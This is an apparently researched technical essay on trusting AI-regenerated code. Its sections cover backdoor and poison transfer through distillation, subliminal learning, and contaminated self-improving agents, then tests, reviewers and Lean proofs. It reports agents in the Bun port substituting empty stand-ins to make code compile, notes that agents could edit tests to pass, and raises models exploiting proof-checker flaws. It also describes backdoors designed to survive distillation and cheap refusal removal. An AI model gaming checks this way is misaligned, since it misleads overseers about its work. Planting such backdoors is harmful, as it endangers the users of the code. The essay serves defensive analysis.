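Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper models that keep much of a larger model's ability. In the simplest version, the student trains on text the teacher generated. In another, it also trains on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens.

At each position in the text, the training process tries to reduce one of these quantities:

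- text only: −log S(y)
- probabilities: Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) ), summed over the possible tokens v

T and S are the probabilities given by the teacher and the student, and y is the token the teacher produced. If the teacher gives an insecure continuation a 1% probability, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that it appears in none of 20 sampled answers, but a student trained on the probabilities receives the 1% every time. Training on probabilities can therefore pass on a tendency that rarely appears in the teacher's text.

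An insecure habit that has no trigger still shows in the text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning data of a 9-billion-weight teacher model, then distilled that model into a 7-billion-weight student from another company's model family. When asked for code that creates passwords, the teacher wrote a predictable version 75.8% of the time and the student 88.5%. The rate of importing an unverified library rose from 58.0% in the teacher to 77.0% in the student.

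This is good evidence that insecure coding can pass from one model to another and become more common in the process. But each flaw appeared in more than half of the teacher model's relevant answers, so checking a few dozen of them for that specific flaw would have found it.

### Backdoors with a trigger

A backdoor that needs a trigger is harder to notice and harder to pass on. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six existing backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, including one based on *Sleeper Agents*. They distilled each backdoored teacher model into student models by training the students to match the teacher's output probabilities on ordinary instructions. The backdoors worked between 10.3% and 93.3% of the time in the teachers, but less than 6% of the time in every student. The triggers almost never occurred in the ordinary instructions,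 so the students had almost no examples of the backdoored behavior to learn from.

De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive distillation, and it worked up to about 60% of the time in student models. They assumed an attacker who controls the teacher's training and can guess what data other people will use for distillation. The backdoor didn't always stay hidden. In one pair of Qwen models, the student answered 45.3% of harmful requests even without the trigger, which ordinary safety tests would reveal.

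Two recent studies compare training methods directly. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026), Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (November 2026), Fu, Zheng and colleagues studied a newer method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Their main backdoor made the model answer harmful requests.

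| Study | What the student learned from | Prompts containing the trigger | How often the backdoor worked in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Teacher's text | None added | 1.7% on average |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities | None added | 20.5% on average, 85.5% at most |
| Fu and colleagues | Teacher's text | 2% | 56.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities for its own text | 2% | 53.3% or 61.7%, depending on the formula |
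| Fu and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities for the student's text | 2% | 89.2% |

The studies' results on text need not conflict, because their students were trained on different examples. Fu and colleagues put the trigger in 2% of the prompts, so some of the teacher's answers displayed the bad behaviour. The students in the October study were trained on no such examples, and their rate of 1.7% was no higher than the 2.2% measured before distillation. Text alone can evidently carry a backdoor if the training prompts trigger it, and otherwise carries little or nothing.

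With the newer method, as few as 0.5% of prompts were enough for the backdoor to work 31.7% to 71.7% of the time, depending on the models. Fu and colleagues also removed every harmful answer the student wrote during training, and the student still learned the backdoor. A company that screened only the text would have missed it, because the teacher's probabilities transmitted it.

They also tested a defence that compares the teacher's probabilities for a prompt with those for a reworded version, and uses those for the reworded version wherever the two differ too much. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. The defence relies on the trigger being an uncommon word, as it was in their tests, so it might work less well against other triggers.

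The students in both studies had at most 8 billion weights, and most of the October results come from a single training run. The backdoors concerned refusals, harmful answers, opinions and style, and none made a student write subtly vulnerable code.

These results mean that anyone who generates code with a distilled model must also trust the teacher model it learned from. A developer might run a small open model on their own computer to avoid relying on an AI company's service, but if the teacher was another company's model, that company's staff and training data could still affect the code.

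### Subliminal learning

A student model can sometimes pick up a trait from a teacher model's text even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, even though a person reading the lists would find nothing to remove.

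The effect normally requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. This is probably because two copies of one model respond to small changes in their weights in nearly the same way, so a student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's other traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the effect is most consistent between related models but notes that it can occur between unrelated ones when the prompts cover many subjects. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Phantom Transfer*, in which a favourable attitude survived filtering and paraphrasing, though by default every training example was poisoned.

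Researchers don't agree on how general the effect is. The title of the paper that describes the cat experiment implies that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, the effect may matter less for models that companies train in full.

The evidence from the October study by Mansurov and colleagues is mixed. They trained student models only on lists of numbers from teacher models, some of which had trained on test questions. One small student scored 8.9 percentage points higher on a science test after training on numbers from one of those teachers than after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers. On a harder test, the difference was only 1.5 points, or about three questions. Two larger students from another model family barely changed on the first test.

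*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the result closest to coding agents. Student models inherited a teacher's preference for an unsafe type of action even after the researchers removed examples containing the relevant keywords. In one test, the preference was for a particular command that changes file permissions. A preference for one command is much simpler than a vulnerability that has to fit the surrounding program, so this doesn't show that harmless-looking text could teach a model to write insecure libraries.

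If it could, the risk would be greatest inside a single company, where successive models may share a base and train on each other's output. The risk would be much lower with public code from many different models.

### Agents that modify themselves

An agent can also carry a flaw forward without any training. This happened when Roesner and Kohno gave tainted practice tasks to agents that rewrite themselves. The attack worked on Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent with their original prompts, but the attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine needed an altered prompt.

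The researchers then let one contaminated version of each agent continue improving itself on new tasks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks turned off the check that a website is genuine.

| Agent and model | After the tainted tasks | After further rounds on clean tasks | After further rounds on a general security test | After rounds designed to undo the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
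| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Agents that had practised only on clean tasks never turned off the check. Neither clean practice nor a general security test helped a contaminated agent much. Only tasks written with knowledge of the original contamination helped, and only Hyperagents then deleted the harmful instruction, while the other two kept some form of it.

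Sonnet 4.5 resisted in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine and wrote a tool that was safe by default, but it wrote insecure code every time in the other two agents. A model's good record in one harness is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

Automated review didn't prevent the contamination either. The Self-Improving Coding Agent submits each proposed change to three model-based reviewers. When it ran on Qwen3.5, all three endorsed turning off the check. When it ran on Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself called the new instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed narrowing it, but the instruction remained in the final version. The researchers later added a reviewer that checked only security. It approved a harmful change in the first round and blocked one in the second.

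The contamination lasted because the clean tasks did not lower a contaminated agent's score. Thompson's backdoor was more robust because it put itself back after someone deleted it from the source. These agents have no such mechanism, and their instructions are in plain English. An owner who suspects a problem can read the instructions, delete the harmful ones, or go back to the original agent.

The experimental conditions also favoured the attack. The practice sets contained only tainted tasks, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks among many ordinary ones would have the same effect. Commercial harnesses normally have more human oversight. For example, Claude Code has written much of its own later code, but people review it.

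### From a poisoned model to the next one

The closest counterpart to Thompson's backdoor would be a loop that runs through public code. A poisoned model would write flawed code, developers would publish it, and another company would train a new model on it. The new model would then write code with the same flaw. Separate experiments support some of these steps.

| Step | What experiments have shown | Largest model tested |
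|---|---|---|
| A poisoned model writes vulnerable code | Yes, most strongly when the attacker controls the fine-tuning | 70 billion weights |
| Developers publish that code without noticing the flaw | Plausible, but these studies don't measure it | None |
| Planted public text changes a model trained on it | Yes, for a simple preference | 1.3 billion weights |
| A new model learns insecure habits from an older one | Yes, when it trains directly on the older model's answers | 7 billion weights |
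| The new model passes the flaw on through published code | These studies don't test it | None |

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether comments planted in public discussions could change which of two named things a model prefers. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, the comments raised the frequency of the answer they promoted from 55.3% to 73.9% when they made up 0.1% of the training tokens. After fine-tuning, that model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. It is encouraging that the effect faded more in the larger models, though the largest had only 1.3 billion weights.

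Poisoned models have passed surprisingly little of their poison into new training data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, used poisoned models to answer the kinds of questions that developers use to generate training data. Less than 0.1% of the resulting text contained the poison, because at most 0.24% of the questions in the collections they examined touched on the poisoned subjects. Poisoning the first model more heavily didn't help, because the attacker had no control over the questions.

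Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to spread from a poisoned model to models trained on its answers, and it affected the later models about as strongly as the first. Ordinary poisoning mostly doesn't carry over at this step, but an attacker who plans for it may still succeed. In the study, the new model trained directly on the poisoned model's answers, whereas a company that collects public code mixes such answers with code from many other sources.

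That mixing should weaken a flaw quickly, whereas Thompson's backdoor passed from one compiler to the next without weakening. Suppose a compromised model writes a certain flaw in 80% of its solutions to some task, and its code makes up 10% of the examples of that task in the next model's training data. If the other examples are secure and the new model copies frequencies exactly, it will write the flaw 8% of the time. If the new model's code also makes up 10% of the examples for the model after that, the rate falls to 0.8%. The student in the password experiment wrote the flaw more often than its teacher, but only about 1.2 times as often, and it had no secure examples from other sources.

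A backdoor triggered by a developer's prompt is also harder to pass on to later models, because the prompt usually stays in a private session and only the code reaches the public. A model trained on that code might learn the flaw, but it would have no way to connect the flaw with the trigger. The flaw would then appear in ordinary tests, where people are more likely to find it.

Common mistakes could carry over more easily than backdoors because they don't need a trigger or an attacker. Models learn insecure habits from public code, and developers publish more code with the same habits, which later models can learn from. Yet the share of working code on SusVibes that was also secure roughly doubled between Claude 4 Sonnet and Fable 5.1, while AI-written code was becoming far more common. On that test, improvements in the models have so far outweighed any harm from this recycling.

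## Checking regenerated code by tests, comparison and proof

A flaw in regenerated code may come from an honest mistake, poisoned data or a bad example, but it is always in the code, where developers can look for it. They can run the code, read it, compare it with other versions or prove that it has certain properties. Each check can remove something from the trusted base, but it also adds the tests, the reviewer or the proof checker.

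### Running the old and new versions side by side

The most direct way to test a rewrite is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, which programmers call differential testing. Someone replacing a date library could give both versions the same 10,000 date strings and investigate every string they interpret differently. Nobody has to work out the right answers first, because the old library supplies them.

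The inputs for the comparison can come from the original's test suite, records of real use, or a fuzzer, a program that generates many unusual inputs. Some differences are harmless, such as a reworded error message, and developers usually set the comparison to ignore them, but each exception could also hide a real fault.

Suppose the two versions agree on a million inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. If they differed on 3 inputs in a million, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no difference (0.999997^1,000,000 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably lower. This is strong evidence that the versions behave alike for ordinary users, but much weaker evidence that they do for attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary users never send.

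A comparison also detects only differences in the behavior it measures. The agent's replacement for Django's password check returned the right answers, but its timing revealed which accounts existed.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the model usage would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, which gives him an interest in the result, but he describes the port's failures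 in detail.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port into the main code on 14 May, when every test passed on all six platforms.

He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he made sure the tests were running. That was sensible, because when he had earlier asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. An agent that can edit the tests has an even easier way to make them pass.

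By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, a very low rate, but all 19 had got past the whole test suite. In one case, the Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch their own mistakes. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of assertion from the version users install, so the work was removed too. The developers' test builds kept the assertion and ran correctly.

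Other defects were found before and after the first stable release. *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026) lists 36 security fixes that Sumner made two days after the merge, but it does not distinguish flaws introduced by the port from older ones. The first stable version in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) labelled 15 fixed bugs as regressions in 1.4.0. One had caused web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less to time out too early. Bun 1.4 also added many new features, so some of the 15 may be unrelated to the port.

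The port also fixed old bugs. The database company Prisma ran the same script on both versions to reproduce a memory leak. On the old version, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions, while on the new one it peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions. This difference came from a fault in the original, and someone has to decide in every such case which version is wrong.

### When the original is wrong

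The old and new versions of a program can agree and both be wrong. Bun's Zig code had an off-by-one error, in which a program miscounts the end of a list by one place, and the agents that translated the code to Rust reproduced it. They also left in a placeholder number that made the list run out of room much sooner, so large projects reached the faulty line. The Rust version stopped there, while the Zig version on macOS and Linux would have written past the end of the list.

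Version 1.4.1 also changed an insecure default in how Bun decided which website's certificate to accept. If that default came from the Zig version, comparing against that version would not have exposed it.

Developers who use the original as their reference therefore still trust its authors to be competent and to act in good faith. The test suite can also be incomplete, as vinext showed.

Even a heavily tested original can be wrong. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has long tested zlib, a very widely used compression library. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how an AI model wrote new fuzzers for about a dozen parts of zlib. The most successful fuzzer found bugs that occur only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as the program sends it. The standard fuzzer varied the data but not the operating system's behaviour. A developer comparing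 a rewrite with zlib could easily have missed these situations, or treated zlib's faulty behaviour as correct.

### What tests can show about rare triggers

Suppose a regenerated login function accepts a secret eight-character password, much as Thompson's altered `login` did. Ordinary keyboard characters allow 95⁸ such passwords, or about 6.6 quadrillion, so a billion random tests would have about a 1 in 6.6 million chance of including the secret password. Comparing the function's outputs with the original's wouldn't improve those odds, because both would return the same result for every other password.

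A coverage report, which lists the lines that ran during the tests, is more useful. If the secret check leads to lines that no test reached, the report will show which ones, and someone can read them. A 150-line replacement may have only a handful of these. This won't find everything, because hidden behaviour can also depend on lines that run every time.

For the kinds of input they cover, tests can therefore remove much of the need to trust a model's competence, but they do very little to remove the need to trust its good faith.

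### Human reviewers

A person can find a secret password by reading the code, without having to guess it. But people are unreliable at spotting vulnerabilities. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily better.

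In an online experiment with 150 participants, reported in *Less Is More* (2022), Larissa Braz and colleagues found that reviewers were about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability when asked to focus on security. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve the results. A team reviewing a regenerated library should therefore explicitly ask for a security review, because a reviewer who is only checking that the code works will probably miss many more vulnerabilities.

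Neither study included deliberately disguised flaws, which are presumably harder to find. A reviewer's approval therefore isn't enough to remove the model from the trusted base.

### Model reviewers

Model reviewers are cheap enough to use on every change. In the Bun port, two copies of Claude reviewed each file that another copy had written. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught some serious mistakes, including code that compiled and looked plausible but freed memory while another library was still using it, then freed it again later.

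Sumner read a lot of the code himself, comparing the two languages side by side, and checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The 19 regressions got past this process too. He didn't compare these reviewers with ones from another company, so it's unclear whether a different model would have caught more.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent frameworks on Python security tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They examined 1,030 results and confirmed 170 patches that passed the functional checks but were still vulnerable. In nearly half of these, the agent had left out a protection that the code needed. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop outside text from running as a system command. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the patch passed because the tests used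 only harmless text.

Some of the frameworks assigned a separate agent to review the code, but these reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures. Bai and colleagues also found similar insecure solutions in different frameworks, possibly because every framework used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. However, they looked only at failures that got through, so their results don't show how many others the reviewers caught. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small. The agents in the ETH Zurich study were much newer and recognised about 70% of the flaws they had just copied.

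A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code can therefore be good at catching accidental mistakes. It offers little protection against deliberately planted flaws, because anyone who has compromised that model's weights has compromised the reviewer too. A reviewer built on another company's model offers better protection because the attacker may not control it, so the developer no longer has to rely solely on the company whose model wrote the code.

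The security company zkSecurity works this way when it audits cryptographic code. It had Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in a library called bron-crypto and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 check the findings, then swapped their roles. This produced 30 findings. The company's experts normally confirm each finding before reporting it, but the library's developers fixed many of these before the experts could check them. zkSecurity builds an AI auditing tool, so it has an interest in showing that the approach works. It also did not publish how many flaws both models missed, so nobody can judge how independent the models were.

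### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to use separately written programs as independent checks on each other. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently and each fails on 1% of inputs, any given two should fail together on only 0.01%.

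John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

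### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers who never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Two programmers working separately then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two versions fail together is

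E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over the inputs and Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies between inputs. People who assume independence count only the first term. They are right only if every input is equally difficult, because otherwise the variance is above zero.

Suppose 2% of inputs each have a 0.5 chance of causing a failure, and the rest never cause one. A single version fails on 1% of inputs (0.02 × 0.5), and two versions fail together on 0.5% (0.02 × 0.5²).

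| | If failures were independent | In Eckhardt and Lee's model |
|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 1% | 1% |
| Two versions both fail | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| At least two of three versions fail | 0.03% | 1% |

The two versions fail together 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions brings no benefit, because on the difficult inputs the majority is wrong half the time, just as a single version is.

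The benefit of majority voting depends on how difficulty is spread across inputs. If 10% of inputs each had a 0.1 chance of causing a failure, a single version would fail on 1% of inputs, and a majority vote of three versions would lower this to 0.28%. Voting works well when only a few programmers make a mistake, but badly when most of them make it.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions produced by different methods. If one method does well on the inputs where the other tends to fail, the versions can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the best argument for using models from different companies, as McDanel proposes.

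### How independent are models from each other?

Most measurements so far, including the 2025 comparison on HELM, show models failing on the same inputs. In the 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues, about 66% of pairs of imperfect programs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72%. Attackers often use edge cases, so the second figure matters more for security than the first.

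The least similar pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the gain expected from independence when three of their programs voted, compared with 43% overall. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. No combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS on its own, so a developer may do better to choose the best model than to combine several.

Programs that fail in different ways can still share a mistake. Nogueira and colleagues read 34 faulty solutions to one problem. The solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most came from the same misunderstanding of the task. The study left out the largest current models, so these figures may not apply to them.

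Ron and colleagues, who repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, traced most of the shared failures to one piece of geometry. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both versions sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

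Their result for voting is also weaker than it first appears, because one very unreliable version caused more than half of the single-version failures. Without it, the average single version failed on about 173 inputs, compared with 131 for groups of three. 56% of single versions never failed, compared with 68% of groups. Voting removed the rare, extreme failures, but some groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two members had made the same mistake.

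### Using a second version

A developer who replaces a library will normally ship one version, so there is nothing to vote on. A second version is more useful as a test. Another company's model can write it from the same specification, and the developer can run both versions on many inputs and investigate each disagreement. In the example with the 0.5 chance, the second version would expose half of the first one's failures, provided the tests included those inputs. Disagreements can also reveal ambiguities in the specification before release.

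Comparing outputs helps much less with a planted backdoor, because the backdoored and clean versions produce the same outputs until someone supplies the trigger. Diverse double-compiling avoids this problem by comparing the programs themselves.

Running both versions in the finished product and comparing their answers would help more. An attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor, and if only one version reacts to it, the answers will differ and the program can stop. But the team would have to maintain both versions and pay to run them. Comparing answers wouldn't reveal a function that returns the right result while secretly copying the data elsewhere. A sandbox that blocks network access defends better against that.

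### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A proof can cover every possible input, including a trigger that nobody would think to test. It needs a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. The proof is a series of logical steps from the program's text to that statement. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules.

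A proof can be very hard to find, but checking it is mechanical, so it doesn't matter who found it. A sound checker would reject a false proof even if it came from a poisoned model. This removes the model from the trusted base for whatever the specification covers, so users don't have to trust its competence or its good faith.

Many compilers already prove some properties of the code they compile. Rust's compiler accepts most code only if it can prove that the code never uses memory after freeing it. Programmers can mark a section `unsafe` to do things that the compiler can't check. When Sumner described the port, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such sections, mostly where it called C or C++ libraries. The compiler checks the other 96% for this mistake, so nobody has to trust Claude to have avoided it there.

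### A verified compression library

Programmers who want to prove more can use Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used C library, to Lean, passed its test suite and proved the code correct. The result, lean-zip, is a good example of regenerated code.

Its main theorem is, in simplified notation,

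decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB (1,024³ bytes). In other words, compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. No amount of testing could establish this, because there are far too many possible files.

The theorem alone doesn't make lean-zip a replacement for zlib, because a pair of functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The project therefore also has proofs about the compression format, and its test suite checks that the code behaves like zlib.

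kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code was verified, and gave Claude several fuzzers and memory checkers. In about 19 hours it ran the code almost 106 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

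One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. A file could falsely list an enormous size for its data, and the program would run out of memory trying to make room for it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program asked for an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation could overflow, and the runtime would set aside far too little. The program could then write past the end of the block. This second bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

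The result is encouraging for verification because an intensive search found no memory errors in the part that the proofs covered, whereas compression libraries written in C have had such errors for decades. kirancodes.me compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, in which researchers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

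### What a proof leaves to trust

| Still trusted | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Leaves out something important | lean-zip's archive reader had no theorems |
| Proof checker | Accepts a false proof | A flaw in Lean's checker, fixed in version 4.32.2 |
| Compiler | Produces a program that differs from the proved code | Thompson's backdoor |
| Runtime | Misbehaves underneath correct code | Lean's memory error |

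The specification usually needs the most attention, because somebody has to think of every property that matters. Nobody had written down Next.js's rule about private responses, so a proof would have missed it just as the tests did. For a library that guesses what date a user meant, even defining correct behaviour may be hard.

Agents can also write specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system in which agents study existing code, decide what to prove about it and write the proofs. In three projects, the agents produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. This finds bugs with little effort, but an agent that chooses the specification may prove something true and unimportant, so a person still has to read the theorems. That is usually less work than reading the code, since theorems can be short; lean-zip's main theorem, for example,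 is four lines long.

Proof checkers can also have bugs. *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* describes how an attempt to disprove a famous conjecture in number theory instead exposed a flaw in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean's developers quickly fixed it. Such bugs are rare, but they could matter more as models generate huge numbers of attempted proofs, since a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find and exploit a flaw. Developers can reduce the risk by running the proof through a second, independently written checker. They should also check which assumptions the proof relies on, because Lean lets programmers assume a statement without proving it.

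Most programmers don't write their software in Lean. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) start from cryptographic code in Rust. Their tools translate the Rust into Lean, AI systems look for proofs, and Lean's kernel checks every proof. Klaus and colleagues conclude that the AI's output can't compromise the soundness of the result. This is right about the proofs, but the proofs are about the translated code. If the translation tool makes a mistake, they may not apply to the Rust program that people run. The Rust compiler also has to be correct.

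Large companies have begun to use these methods. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." It also describes a Google team using Lean to verify `unsafe` Rust code. When the tools can't analyse an operation, the Google system lets developers state what it does and assumes the statement is true, so these statements become part of the trusted base.

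Cryptography suits this approach because it often has exact published specifications. A proof that the code matches its specification would answer much of Huntley's doubt about the cryptographic code he had generated, even for someone who isn't a cryptographer. But code that computes the right answer can still leak a key through its timing, and the proof wouldn't rule this out unless the specification does.

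A developer with such a proof still relies on the checker, the compiler and the runtime, but thousands of other people use these too. When someone finds a flaw in one of them, its maintainers can publish an advisory and a fix for everyone.

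## Who controls the model, and how a user can tell which model wrote the code

Few teams will read all the code a model writes for them or prove it correct. They depend on the people who can change the model's output for whatever they leave unchecked. If a team has one model replace 120 libraries, it depends on the same few people for all 120. The product's name may not reveal who those people are.

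### Who can change the output

Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, sells a model called Composer 2 as its own. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere built it on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Anyone who used Composer 2 to rewrite a library before then was relying on Moonshot without knowing it. Ownership can also change. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX is due to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

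| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The developer that trains the model | The training data, the training process and the original weights |
| Anyone who fine-tunes or repackages open weights | The altered weights and the name they carry |
| The company that serves the model | Which weights run, on what software and with what settings |
| Whoever writes the system instructions | Text that the model reads before the user's request |

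When a developer uses Claude through Claude Code, Anthropic fills all four roles. With open weights, which anyone can download, a different party may fill each role.

Altering open weights can be cheap. According to a congressional report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu originally refused about 95% of the dangerous requests in a test. An estimated $4,400 of further work cut that to 3–6%. Removing refusals is a crude change, so the figure doesn't show what it would cost to make a model write subtly flawed code.

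Changing a model's system instructions takes almost no effort. In May 2025 Musk's AI company xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The weights had not changed. People noticed because the subject was out of place, but they would probably take much longer to notice a change that only made code slightly worse.

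### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A company that hosts a model on its servers can replace it at any time. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same easy programming problems to the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. The code had not necessarily become worse, but any tool that expected the old format would have stopped working.

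A hosted model's output can also change while its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic traced one to a bug in the compiler for Google's AI chips. Companies usually let customers request a dated version of a model, which prevents most surprises, but customers have to trust the company to run that version. Companies eventually retire old versions.

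Downloaded weights stay the same until the user changes them. The user can record their hash, keep them for years and run them on a machine disconnected from the internet. But nobody can fix or withdraw every copy, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company that discovered poison in a hosted model's training data could take the model offline the same day, but if the weights were public, it could only warn people to stop using them.

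The difference matters less for regenerated code than for a chatbot, because later changes to a model don't affect code it has already written. But replacing 120 libraries may take months, and a hosted model could change several times during that period. If a team records only "written by Claude" or "written by GPT", it can't tell which version wrote which file.

### One supplier for many programs

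Suppose 1,000 companies each rely on a different maintainer, and each maintainer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker through. On average, one company a year is attacked, and the chance of at least one attack in any year is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If all 1,000 companies instead rely on a single model provider with the same risk, the average is still one company a year, but no company is attacked in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year the attacker can reach all of them.

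For any single company, the risk is the same whether attacks hit companies at different times or all at once. The total harm is probably greater when they come at once, because there aren't enough specialists to help 1,000 companies in the same week. If that shortage made each attack five times as harmful, the provider would have to be more than five times as safe as a typical maintainer to reduce the total harm.

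The comparison is a little unfair to the model provider, since companies don't really rely on 1,000 different maintainers. More than 2,000 packages depended directly on LiteLLM alone, and a rewrite often replaces one widely shared supplier like this with another, larger one.

A large supplier has some advantages. It can pay a security team, whereas the volunteer behind XZ Utils had nobody to help him vet a new co-maintainer. Governments can also keep track of a few large suppliers. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evaluations of four Chinese models since April 2026. No agency could examine each of the 200 accounts that published packages for the application in the earlier example. Customers can sue a large company, though its terms of service usually limit what they could recover.

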